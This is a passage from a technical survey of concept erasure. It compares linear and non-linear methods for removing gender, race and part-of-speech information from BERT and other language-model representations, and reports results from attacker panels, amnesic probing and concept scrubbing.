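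Such a model, followed by a second logistic regression, amounts to a neural network with one hidden layer of four to eight units. The result is therefore direct evidence that a very small non-linear classifier can recover gender from linearly erased biographies, as larger ones could from word vectors. It is a worst case for gender leaking through the prediction task, because Ravfogel and colleagues chose the classes to reveal gender rather than to name professions.

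Some of the 28 professions are heavily male or female, so when an ordinary classifier for all 28 correctly predicts one of these, its prediction still reveals a good deal about the person's gender. No eraser can prevent this while keeping those predictions accurate.

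## Erasure against non-linear probes, tested on the same biographies

LEACE gives men and women the same average representation, which is enough to stop linear probes. A non-linear probe can use any other difference between the groups, such as spread or shape. To stop every probe, an eraser would have to give the groups identical distributions. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, call this problem largely open. Existing methods all train an eraser to make the distributions approximately identical.

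### Linear erasure on more features

An early approach applied linear erasure to a larger set of features. Every kernel k(x, x′), which scores how similar two representations are, corresponds to a list of features φ such that k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). For a quadratic kernel, the list contains the units and all their pairwise products. In 2022, Shauli Ravfogel and three colleagues adapted linear adversarial erasure to such lists. On the XOR code, the quadratic kernel's list includes the hidden bit as the feature h₁h₂, which a linear eraser can then delete.

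An eraser built for one kernel can miss a concept that a different kernel would expose. Suppose three units are each +1 or −1 at random, and the concept is whether the product h₁h₂h₃ is positive. Within each class, every unit averages 0, and so does every product of two different units. A quadratic attacker therefore can't beat a constant guess under log loss, and a quadratic eraser has nothing to remove. But an attacker with a cubic kernel has h₁h₂h₃ among its features and can predict the concept perfectly. Saillenfest and Lemberger report that kernelized versions of linear erasure don't remove all the protected information.

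### Spreading out each group

FaRM, the eraser that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi compared with the Adversarial Scrubber, trains a neural network to push apart representations that share a label. If men's vectors spread out to fill the available space, and women's do too, the groups should overlap. KRaM (2023) is a kernelized variant. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, give its objective as

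maximise R(Z | K) − λ·|R(Z) − b|, where R(Z | K) = ½·log₂ det(I + (d/Nε²)·(ZZᵀ ⊙ K))

The N rows of Z are the erased vectors, each with d units, and ε is a tolerance. K contains the similarity between each pair of people's labels. R(Z) is the same formula without K. It is roughly the number of bits needed to record the vectors to within ε, so it grows as they spread out, and b is its value before erasure. If K is 1 for two people of the same gender and 0 otherwise, the determinant splits into one factor for men and one for women. The first term then rewards spreading out each group separately, while the second keeps the overall spread close to its original value.

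These determinants depend only on the average squares and pairwise products of the units, so they can't detect the three-unit code above. Both classes are spread as evenly as possible across the three units, which maximises the first term for vectors of that length, but the concept can still be read from h₁h₂h₃. The objective doesn't rule out such a code, though a trained network may never produce one. Saillenfest and Lemberger also object that FaRM and KRaM learn reversible functions, which lose no information and only become nearly irreversible during training.

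### Following a probe's gradient

*Shielded Representations* introduced a non-linear relative of INLP called iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP). Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, describe it as repeatedly training a non-linear probe and pulling representations toward the probe's decision boundary. If f(x) is the probe's score and is 0 on the boundary, the shortest step there is approximately

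x′ = x − f(x)·∇f(x) / |∇f(x)|²

For a linear probe f(x) = w·x, this is exactly INLP's projection. With a non-linear probe, the gradient differs from point to point, so representations move in different directions.

Such a step can produce a representation unlike any that a real text would produce, and so damage other concepts. Avitan and colleagues hypothesise that natural representations lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that edits along this surface do less damage. Their method, MANCE, repeats four steps:

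1. Train a neural network to predict the concept, replacing it every eight rounds, and compute its gradient at each representation.
2. Find each representation's nearest neighbours among the unedited ones, and the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
3. Keep only the part of the gradient along these directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation, and rescale the result to a vector u of length 1.
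4. Subtract some of the representation's component along u:

x′ = x − λ(u·x)u, where λ = min(λ_max, εr/|u·x|)

Here r is the average distance to the neighbours, so no step is longer than a fraction ε of that distance. A stronger version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and also deletes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most. IGBP and MANCE, like INLP, remove what their own probes find, so they offer no guarantee against other kinds of attacker.

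### Matching the distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, LEOPARD, directly measures how much the two groups' distributions differ. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the distance between the groups' average kernel features:

MMD² = E[k(x₁, x₁′)] + E[k(x₀, x₀′)] − 2E[k(x₁, x₀)]

The vectors x₁ and x₁′ are independent draws from one group, and x₀ and x₀′ from the other. With the linear kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′, MMD² is |m₁ − m₀|², which LEACE sets to zero. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/2σ²), MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For example, the classes of the distance code have the same mean, so their linear MMD² is 0, but their Gaussian MMD² with σ = 1 is 1 + 0.568 − 1.213 = 0.355.

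To make the MMD small, LEOPARD learns a projection that keeps r perpendicular directions and deletes the rest. The eraser is therefore linear, although its objective is non-linear. It can remove a distance code only by deleting the whole axis, along with anything else stored there. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that plain LEOPARD was poor at removing strong linear signals, so they also tested a "cascaded" version that applies a form of LEACE first.

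Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a neural network as the eraser. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the squared size of the covariance between two variables' kernel features. If a concept has two values, coded as one 0/1 label for each, and a share p of examples has the first, this reduces to

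HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)²·MMD²

The derivation is the same as for LEACE's covariance p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), with averages of kernel features in place of averages of activations. So Obliviator and LEOPARD penalise the same kind of difference between men and women, but Obliviator can bend the space as well as delete parts of it. Leaving out the adjustable weights, it trains an encoder in each round i to minimise

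HSIC(Zⁱ, S) − HSIC(Zⁱ, Y) − HSIC(Zⁱ, X) − HSIC(Zⁱ, Xⁱ)

S is gender, Y is profession, X is the original representation, and Xⁱ and Zⁱ are the round's input and output. The unsupervised version omits the Y term. Each round then looks for functions of Zⁱ that vary strongly with X, Xⁱ and Y but have no covariance with gender, and uses them to help prepare the next round's input. Training a single encoder in one stage gave worse and unstable results. Akbari and colleagues also warn that training the encoder for too long before adding the erasure term can let it learn representations too complex for smooth kernel functions to constrain. A Gaussian kernel can detect any dependence in principle, but it may need a lot of data to detect a very irregular one.

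Simai and colleagues train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a representation and then rebuild it. Their encoder e turns a BERT vector x into a code of 512 numbers, and the decoder d rebuilds x from the code and the gender label c. They minimise

average of |x − d(e(x), c)|² + λ·HSIC(e(x), c)

The code e(x) is the erased representation. The decoder receives the gender label separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it. Computing e(x) for a new biography doesn't require the label.

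Simai and colleagues argue that reconstruction is a better objective for preserving information than Obliviator's HSIC(Z, X). Multiplying every code by a tiny number loses no information, but it shrinks HSIC with a fixed Gaussian kernel towards zero. Maximising HSIC may therefore favour codes that suit the kernel over those that preserve the most information. Obliviator normalises its codes, but Simai and colleagues say this doesn't generally solve the problem.

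### What the autoencoder theorem proves

Simai and colleagues prove a theorem about codes that meet two ideal conditions. They assume that the representation is x = f(u, c), where u is everything other than the concept c, u and c are independent, and different pairs (u, c) never give the same x. They state the result for discrete variables. The two conditions are that the code Z is independent of c in the whole population, and that the decoder reconstructs x perfectly from Z and c. Then

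I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U)

and no other code that is computed from x and independent of c can contain more information about x.

The proof is short. Z is a function of X, so adding C to X tells us nothing more about Z, and

I(X; Z) = I(X, C; Z) = I(C; Z) + I(X; Z | C)

The first term on the right is 0 by independence. The second is H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C), and H(X | Z, C) is 0 because reconstruction is perfect.

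The theorem assumes that erasure succeeded, since one of its conditions is that the code is independent of c. It shows that a code meeting both conditions has lost nothing else. Simai and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover the training procedure, which works from finite samples and can reach an imperfect solution. The assumption that u is independent of c also fails for the biographies, because men and women are distributed differently across professions.

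Their own measurements on tweets suggest that training didn't make the codes independent of race. They computed the HSIC between codes and race on new tweets, then recomputed it 500 times with shuffled labels. If the codes and race were independent, a test at the 5% level would find dependence in about one sample in 20. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test found dependence in none of 20 samples. With 5,000, it found dependence in 13 of 20 samples for codes from the mention data and 10 of 20 for codes from the sentiment data. The codes therefore still depend on race, but much less than BERT's vectors do, since HSIC fell by a factor of at least 67.

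### Results on the biographies

The table shows results for BERT vectors and all 28 professions. Saillenfest and Lemberger used neural networks from the scikit-learn library to predict both gender and profession, and averaged five runs. Simai and colleagues used networks with five hidden layers. They trained each gender attacker three times and kept the highest accuracy.

| Method | Tested by | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
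|---|---|---|---|
| None | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD, 10 dimensions kept | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 58.8 | 53.4 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 kept | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 kept | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | Simai and colleagues | about 56 | about 56 |
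| Obliviator, with profession labels | Simai and colleagues | about 56 | about 61 |
| Autoencoder | Simai and colleagues | about 56 | about 74 |

Always guessing the most common gender is right 53.5% of the time in the first set of tests and 53.7% in the second. Results from the two sets aren't comparable, because a weaker attacker can make an eraser look better. Neither set is comparable with LEACE's chance-level result in the previous section, which was against linear attackers.

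Within the first set, cascaded LEOPARD with 150 dimensions kept more information about professions than FaRM and KRaM and leaked less gender. But the ranking depends on the metric, since FaRM had the longest description length for gender, at 237 kilobits, compared with 212 for KRaM and about 193 for each version of LEOPARD. Saillenfest and Lemberger used their own implementations of FaRM and KRaM, so the methods' inventors might have got better results.

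In the second set, the autoencoder kept 13 to 18 points more accuracy on professions than Obliviator at about the same leakage. This large difference supports reconstruction as a way to preserve information. The autoencoder also needs only one training stage, so Obliviator's failure with single-stage training probably doesn't reflect a general limit on such erasers. But for every method, Simai and colleagues trained the eraser from five random starts and reported the one with the best trade-off, so the results look better than a typical run would.

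Avitan and colleagues instead measure damage by the accuracy lost on other concepts, and test 119 combinations of concept, model and setting. They report that MANCE++ leaks less than Obliviator under the same limits on this damage. MANCE also keeps the original number of units, so an edited vector can go back into the network, which isn't always possible with Obliviator's output.

### Building a panel of attackers

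Simai and colleagues also tested their codes against a separate four-layer network, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a label from the most similar training examples. All values are accuracies in percent.

| Attacker | Gender, biographies | Profession, biographies | Race, mention tweets | Race, sentiment tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest label | 53.7 | about 30 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
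| Four-layer network | 55.6 | 73.3 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Support vector machine | 54.3 | 75.4 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 74.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

On the biographies, the three attackers reached 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy on gender, while accuracy on profession was 73% to 75%. The best attacker was 3.1 points above the gender baseline. If the test set had about 100,000 biographies, as in Saillenfest and Lemberger's split, the standard error would be only about 0.16 points, so the leak would be real but small.

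On the mention tweets, the network beat guessing by 2.8 points, while nearest neighbours beat guessing by 7.2. But after INLP on word vectors, a neural network was the stronger attacker. A panel should therefore include attackers that work in different ways, not just networks of several sizes.

Each attacker also needs a fair chance to succeed. Simai and colleagues tried seven settings for the support vector machine and two for nearest neighbours. Pont and Garth chose their network's depth, learning rate and stopping time on validation data. Retraining a network from new random starts helps because a single run can settle on a poor solution. The best run should also be chosen on validation data, since picking the highest test score slightly exaggerates the leak. Running the same attackers on the original representations checks that they can find the concept when it is there.

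The amount of data also matters, as the tests of independence on tweets showed. If the attacker's accuracy is still rising as it gets more examples, the test has only measured how much the attacker can recover with that many examples. Researchers should also retrain the eraser from several random starts and report the result that leaks the most alongside the average.

An attacker may also know which eraser was used. Simai and colleagues tested this case on methods that steer a language model's activations away from toxicity. One of them, MiMiC, maps activations so that toxic and non-toxic ones have the same mean and covariance. New probes detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy after MiMiC and 84.9% after its map was reversed, close to the 86.8% for untouched activations.

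### Gender within a profession

LEACE hides gender across the whole dataset but not necessarily within each profession, and it can even create a leak there. Suppose one unit stores gender, with g = +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and another stores profession, with y = +1 for a surgeon and −1 for a nurse. Let both genders and both professions be equally common, and let 88.5% of people be male surgeons or female nurses. The average of g·y is then ρ = 0.77. The covariance of the two units with gender is (1, ρ), and the direction that reads gender is (1, 0), so LEACE gives

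r(g, y) = (g, y) − (1, ρ)·g = (0, y − ρg)

The second unit now has these values:

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.23 | 1.77 |
| Nurse | −1.77 | −0.23 |

After the erasure, the profession unit averages 0 for both men and women, so no linear probe beats a constant guess under log loss. But a threshold at 1 perfectly separates male from female surgeons, and one at −1 does the same for nurses. Before the erasure, the unit carried no information about gender within either profession. A non-linear probe can now recover gender without being given the profession, because each of the four combinations of gender and profession has a different value.

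Pont and Garth found the same pattern in real biographies of surgeons and nurses, 88% of whom had the gender typical of their profession. They first compressed the BERT vectors to 128 dimensions. They measured leakage as 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of an attacker's accuracy on men and on women, so guessing gives 0% leakage and perfect prediction gives 100%. They tuned the erasers to keep linear leakage below 10% on the whole dataset, then trained a separate linear attacker for each profession and a non-linear attacker on everyone. The table gives percentages.

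| Method | Linear leakage within professions | Non-linear leakage overall | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 98.9 | 96.8 |
| INLP | 77.6 | 93.6 | 71.7 |
| LEACE | 95.1 | 98.1 | 76.6 |
| LEOPARD | 95.0 | 98.0 | 76.6 |
| Obliviator | 86.4 | 93.4 | 75.1 |
| KRaM | 58.7 | 76.6 | 68.2 |

After LEACE, a linear attacker given the profession could identify gender almost as well as before. He et al. found the same problem in chest radiographs.

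The high leakage after LEOPARD and Obliviator doesn't contradict their results on all 28 professions. Among settings that passed the linear test, Pont and Garth chose the ones that best preserved accuracy on professions, so these erasers may not have removed as much as they could. The leakage scores also use a different scale from the accuracies in the earlier tables. The results do show that a low overall score from a linear attacker is weak evidence that the other two kinds of leakage are low.

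### The cost of erasing a correlated concept

If a representation is independent of gender, so is every prediction computed from it. A classifier of surgeons and nurses must then label the same share q of men and women as surgeons. In Pont and Garth's test data, 87.0% of the men and 10.5% of the women are surgeons, and men make up 40.9% of the total. The classifier's error rate is therefore at least

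0.409·|0.870 − q| + 0.591·|q − 0.105|

The error rate is lowest at q = 0.105, where it is 31.3%, so no eraser that fully removes gender can allow more than 68.7% accuracy on this task. Accuracy was 96.8% before erasure, and always guessing "nurse" gives 58.2%.

Accuracy above this limit shows that some gender information remains, without the need for an attacker. In the table above, every eraser except KRaM allowed accuracy above the limit of 68.7%. KRaM stayed below it but still had 76.6% non-linear leakage, so staying below the limit doesn't prove complete removal. Pont and Garth propose training a network to disentangle gender from profession before erasure, which raised accuracy after LEACE from 76.6% to 94.7%. That is far above the limit, and non-linear leakage was 98.6%. They describe their results as better task performance at the same *linear* leakage, not as complete removal.

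The limit is probably much higher for all 28 professions, because most of them are less divided by gender. Simai and colleagues also simulated how the information lost to erasure depends on the correlation. They generated representations from three random numbers and a four-valued concept, and gradually increased the concept's dependence on the first number. After erasure, attackers stayed near chance at predicting the concept at every level of dependence, and the two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. The code lost more information about the first number as the dependence grew, but kept most of it while the dependence was moderate.

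An eraser could instead hide gender only within each profession and leave the professions readable. For the surgeons and nurses, the uncertainty about gender is 0.98 bits, and knowing someone's profession reduces it by 0.47 bits. Even perfect erasure within professions would leave those 0.47 bits available to anyone who can read the profession from the representation.

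## Erasing parts of speech from BERT to see whether it uses them

The erasers described so far hide a concept from whoever receives the representations. Researchers also use them to test whether the network itself uses the concept, which a probe can't show. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased a property from BERT's internal representations, ran the rest of the network, and measured how its predictions changed. They argue that if the predictions get worse, BERT was using the property.

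### The test and its two controls

BERT learns by predicting hidden words from their context. Its standard small version has 12 layers and 768 activations per word. Elazar and colleagues took the last layer's vectors and erased six properties, one at a time: a word's grammatical role (its dependency label), its fine and coarse part-of-speech tags, its named-entity label (such as "person"), whether it starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. They ran INLP until a linear classifier came within one point of the majority baseline, then used BERT's output layer to predict the word from the edited vector. In the main experiment the word was visible to BERT, so the model only had to reproduce it. Before any erasure, it did so 94% of the time.

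Any large edit can damage a network, so the experiment included two controls. The first removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this does as much harm as erasing the property, the harm from erasure is not evidence that the property mattered. The second restores the property by attaching 32 learned numbers that identify the correct label and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label can explain the damage. All values in the table are percentages except those in the directions column.

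| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (baseline) | Words right, property erased | Words right, random directions removed | Words right, label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
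| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Erasing parts of speech or named entities did much more harm than removing random directions. The result for dependency labels is harder to interpret, because INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions and removing that many at random did nearly as much harm. Erasing phrase boundaries did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process these boundaries in earlier layers.

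When the words were hidden from BERT, erasing coarse tags mostly affected function words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" after the erasure. Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it. One would expect this pattern if the erasure removed grammatical category, and it is more specific evidence of that than the overall drop in accuracy.

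### Decodable and used

Elazar and colleagues conclude that how well a property can be probed doesn't show how much BERT relies on it. They found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much BERT's accuracy at predicting words falls when the property is erased (p = 0.87). But with only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Raw probe accuracies are also a poor measure because the baselines range from 11% to 86%. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats its baseline gives a correlation of 0.77 in the same data.

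In all six cases, BERT also lost more accuracy when INLP had to remove more directions to erase the property. Elazar and colleagues recognise this confound and decline to rank the properties by importance. The correlation is therefore weak evidence either way. Phrase boundaries are better evidence for their conclusion, since a linear probe beat the baseline by about 25 points, but erasing the information the probe could extract made BERT no worse.

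### How erasure can find a use that isn't there

Kumar and colleagues argue that INLP can damage a network that never used the concept. They prove that a classifier for the concept may also use features of the main task, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. A correlation between the two sets of features among the examples nearest the classifier's boundary is enough to cause this. Deleting the classifier's direction then harms the network's performance on the main task.

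A small example shows how this works. One unit holds profession (+1 for a surgeon, −1 for a nurse) and the other holds gender (positive for men), with a stronger gender signal for people in the less typical profession:

| | Male surgeon | Female nurse | Male nurse | Female surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 3) | (1, −3) |
| After one INLP step | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 2) | (2, −2) |

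INLP's classifier is a support vector machine, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. A boundary that uses only the gender unit is at distance 1 from the nearest points. A slanted one, with weights (1, 1), is at distance √2 ≈ 1.41 from all four, so the classifier prefers it. Deleting that direction turns the first unit into

(profession − gender)/2

After erasure, a profession classifier that reads only the first unit, and so never used gender, gives male surgeons and female nurses the same score. Anyone using an amnesic test would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on gender.

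Neither control would catch this mistake. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, removing a random direction would barely change either unit. Returning the gender label would restore the accuracy completely, because adding 1 to the first unit for men and subtracting 1 for women gives 1, −1, −1 and 1, which are the values for profession. So recovery shows that the label is enough to repair the damage, but not that the original network relied on it.

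Kumar and colleagues found similar damage in trained networks. They trained classifiers only on examples with a single value of the concept, so that the classifiers didn't use it, then applied INLP while keeping the classifiers fixed. In one task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never". Accuracy fell to chance whenever the task label and the concept label were correlated in the data that INLP used. On two sets of tweets, it fell below 60%.

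Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task where the labels agreed 80% of the time, they stopped INLP when the classifier's accuracy began to drop. At that point, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the erasure. They conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that these classifiers used the concept.

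Shauli Ravfogel, the lead author of INLP and R-LACE, replied in the discussion of the LessWrong post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*. He accepted that such constructions exist and that his methods rely on correlation, which he said his group had already acknowledged. But he maintained that the methods work in practice and that researchers can test how robust the directions are, as *Amnesic Probing* did. He also thought the constructions don't explain why INLP has to remove so many dimensions, since this happens even on its own training data.

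He seems right about the dimensions, since his point follows from the difference between reading and storing directions described earlier. But the defence that the methods work in practice is weaker for amnesic probing than for hiding gender. To hide gender, an eraser only has to make it unreadable, and some collateral damage is acceptable. Amnesic probing measures how much the erasure damages the model's predictions, so collateral damage distorts the result. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) cautions more generally against drawing causal conclusions from edits to representations, because it is often impossible to ensure that they change only the property of interest.

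### Two repeats with gentler erasure

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on BERT with 18 coarse part-of-speech tags and visible words, erasing the tags at one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds and a classifier could still beat the majority baseline. Erasure with LEACE had little effect on BERT's predictions before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, whereas INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the causal effect of parts of speech is concentrated in layer 11, although linear probes detect them best at earlier layers.

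The original study also found that erasing coarse tags had the largest effect at layer 11 when the words were visible, so the gentler method confirms that result. When the words were hidden, the effect was largest around layer 3 and at layer 12, but Belrose and colleagues didn't repeat that version of the test.

But the peak at layer 11 doesn't show that BERT uses parts of speech mainly there, because later layers have more opportunity to rebuild what an early erasure removes. Elazar and colleagues measured this rebuilding by training new probes on the layers after the erased one. Compared with the untouched network, these probes lost only 6 to 13 points when the team erased the tags at one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points when it erased them at a higher layer. An early erasure may therefore have a small effect because BERT rebuilds the tags.

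Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the last-layer test with all its controls for the dependency and part-of-speech labels. They compared INLP with LEACE and with Mean Projection, which deletes the differences between class means. The table gives the percentage of visible words that BERT predicted correctly after erasure, compared with 94.1% before. The figures in brackets are for erasing the same number of random directions.

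| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.1 (12.3) | 12.3 (56.5) | 61.9 (89.7) |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean Projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In the repeat, INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions, while Mean Projection and LEACE removed 41, 45 and 12. The results changed most clearly for fine part-of-speech tags. Erasing them did far more harm than random removal in the original study, but less in the repeat. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in INLP, which needed more rounds this time. An INLP result can therefore change from positive to negative between runs. Results from Mean Projection and LEACE both support the original conclusion that the tags matter, but the loss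 is 23 to 29 points instead of 82.

Erasing dependency labels had done the most damage, but now did less than erasing fine tags. Most of the original 87-point loss therefore came from the number of dimensions removed. Erasing coarse tags still had an effect, but with LEACE the loss fell from 32 points to 4. When BERT had to predict hidden words, LEACE lowered its accuracy from 57.0% to 48.2%, 37.6% and 50.4% for the three properties, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point.

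Returning the labels brought accuracy to about 97% in every case after Mean Projection or LEACE, but to only 87% for dependency labels and 92% for fine tags after INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take this as evidence that the newer methods remove less unrelated information. They report single runs. They also dropped the other three properties, partly because the data weren't available, so nobody has repeated the null result for phrase boundaries in this way.

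Random removal is also a weaker control when few directions are removed, because the differences between class means contain much more of the variation in the data than random directions do. After Mean Projection erased dependency labels, the edited vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with the originals, compared with 0.97 after random removal. Both methods removed the same number of directions, but Mean Projection changed the vectors more. A stronger control would remove directions that separate the words equally well but carry no grammatical meaning.

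Elazar and colleagues had tried something close to this by running INLP on Hewitt and Liang's random tags, which give each distinct word an arbitrary label. This did more damage than erasing random directions but less than erasing real properties. They considered the control unsuitable because it removes information about which word is which, which is needed to predict words. But erasing real parts of speech removes some of the same information, so the comparison seems useful.

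LEACE's gentler erasure makes the false alarm that Kumar and colleagues describe smaller, but doesn't rule it out. In the earlier example of surgeons and nurses, LEACE left a profession unit that varied with gender. A classifier that used only profession would still classify everyone correctly, but its scores would now depend on gender.

### Erasing at every layer

If later layers can rebuild a concept, one remedy is to erase it again at each layer. INLP does too much damage for this, but LEACE makes it practical. Belrose and colleagues call the procedure *concept scrubbing*:

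1. Fit LEACE to the input of the first layer and erase the concept there.
2. Run the layer on the erased representations.
3. Fit a new LEACE map to the output, erase again, and continue to the last layer.

They fit the maps in order because each erasure changes what the following layers receive. Maps fitted to the original network could therefore fail to erase some of the concept.

They scrubbed parts of speech from seven language models that predict the next token, using about 4 million tokens to fit the maps and another 4 million to test them. The comparison method, SAL, also deletes the directions that covary with the concept, but doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. The last column is the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency, ignoring context.

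| Model | Untouched | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

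Belrose and colleagues see strong evidence that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. Erasing this information clearly makes the models worse, but the size of the effect is doubtful. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a table of token frequencies. Losing grammatical information can't explain that by itself, because the table doesn't use context. The scrubbed activations were probably so unlike those produced in training that later layers could no longer process them properly. Belrose and colleagues say that the method still needs much validation, and they want tests with much narrower concepts.

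### What a null effect can hide

When an erasure has no effect, the network may not use the concept, or it may use a copy that the eraser missed. *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* gives an example with gender in GPT-2. Halfway through the network, deleting the one direction found by a linear classifier hardly changed the text GPT-2 wrote. A new classifier could still identify gender with 90% accuracy, down from 95%. R-LACE found a different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the first. Deleting that direction reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 50%, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" fitted better. The evidence about its writing is a few sample texts, but it shows how erasing the wrong direction can make a concept look unused when the network does use it.

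Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) describe the general problem in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* If a layer stores two identical copies of a sentence's structure, a probe may learn to read one while the network reads the other, and editing the probe's copy then won't affect the network's output. To see whether BERT stores such copies, they estimated how much information each half of its fourth-layer vector contains about a word's depth in the grammatical tree. The estimates were 2.2 and 2.6 nats for the halves (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) and only 2.7 for the whole vector, so much of the information was in both halves.

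They solved this by switching off random inputs while training the probe, which forces it to use every copy of the information. In a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, edits based on ordinary probes had produced no evidence that the model used syntax, but edits based on the new probes produced some.

LEACE removes linear copies within a single vector, because it equalises the class means in every unit at once. It doesn't remove non-linear copies, or linear copies stored in a neighbouring word's vector, such as a direction meaning "the previous word is a determiner". In the earlier example x = (s, n, sn), LEACE deletes s, but a layer with a few hidden units can rebuild it from n and sn. If the network had been using that non-linear copy instead of the direction, erasing the direction would change nothing, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network didn't use s. The recovery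 in later layers after early erasures shows that BERT can rebuild parts of speech, but not which kind of copy it rebuilds them from.

In fact, BERT's own predictions show that linear erasure leaves plenty of information about parts of speech in the last layer. As with gender in the biographies of surgeons and nurses, complete erasure of the tag would limit how accurate the predictions could be. Suppose for simplicity that every word has just one coarse tag. A prediction can only be right if its tag is right, so after complete erasure

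share of words right ≤ Σₜ P(predicted word has tag t)·P(true tag is t) ≤ share of the commonest tag

The most common tag covers 31.8% of words, so without information about the tags, BERT could predict at most about that share of words correctly. This limit is approximate because some words have several tags. BERT still got 61.9% of visible words right after INLP in the original study and 90.2% after LEACE, so it must have had a good deal of information about the tags. Ravfogel and colleagues' many-class classifiers showed that choosing the highest score can reveal information that linear probes miss.

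Elazar and colleagues hoped that researchers would eventually replace INLP with non-linear erasers. That wouldn't settle whether BERT uses parts of speech. The tag is part of the answer BERT has to predict, so erasing it completely would push accuracy down to the limit however BERT worked. Linear erasure can measure only how much BERT's predictions depend on the tag information stored as directions.

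Replacing a concept's value avoids some of these difficulties. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared removal with replacement by editing BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which determines the verb form. Before any edit, BERT predicted the right form 98.6% of the time. They scored each edit's completeness from 0 to 1 with separate probes, which should give singular and plural equal probability after a removal and give the new value high probability after a replacement. In the last layer, the removal methods INLP and R-LACE scored 0.33 and 0.30, while the replacement method AlterRep scored 1.00. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the representation to the other side of their boundaries. At most settings, it made BERT predict the wrong verb form almost every time.

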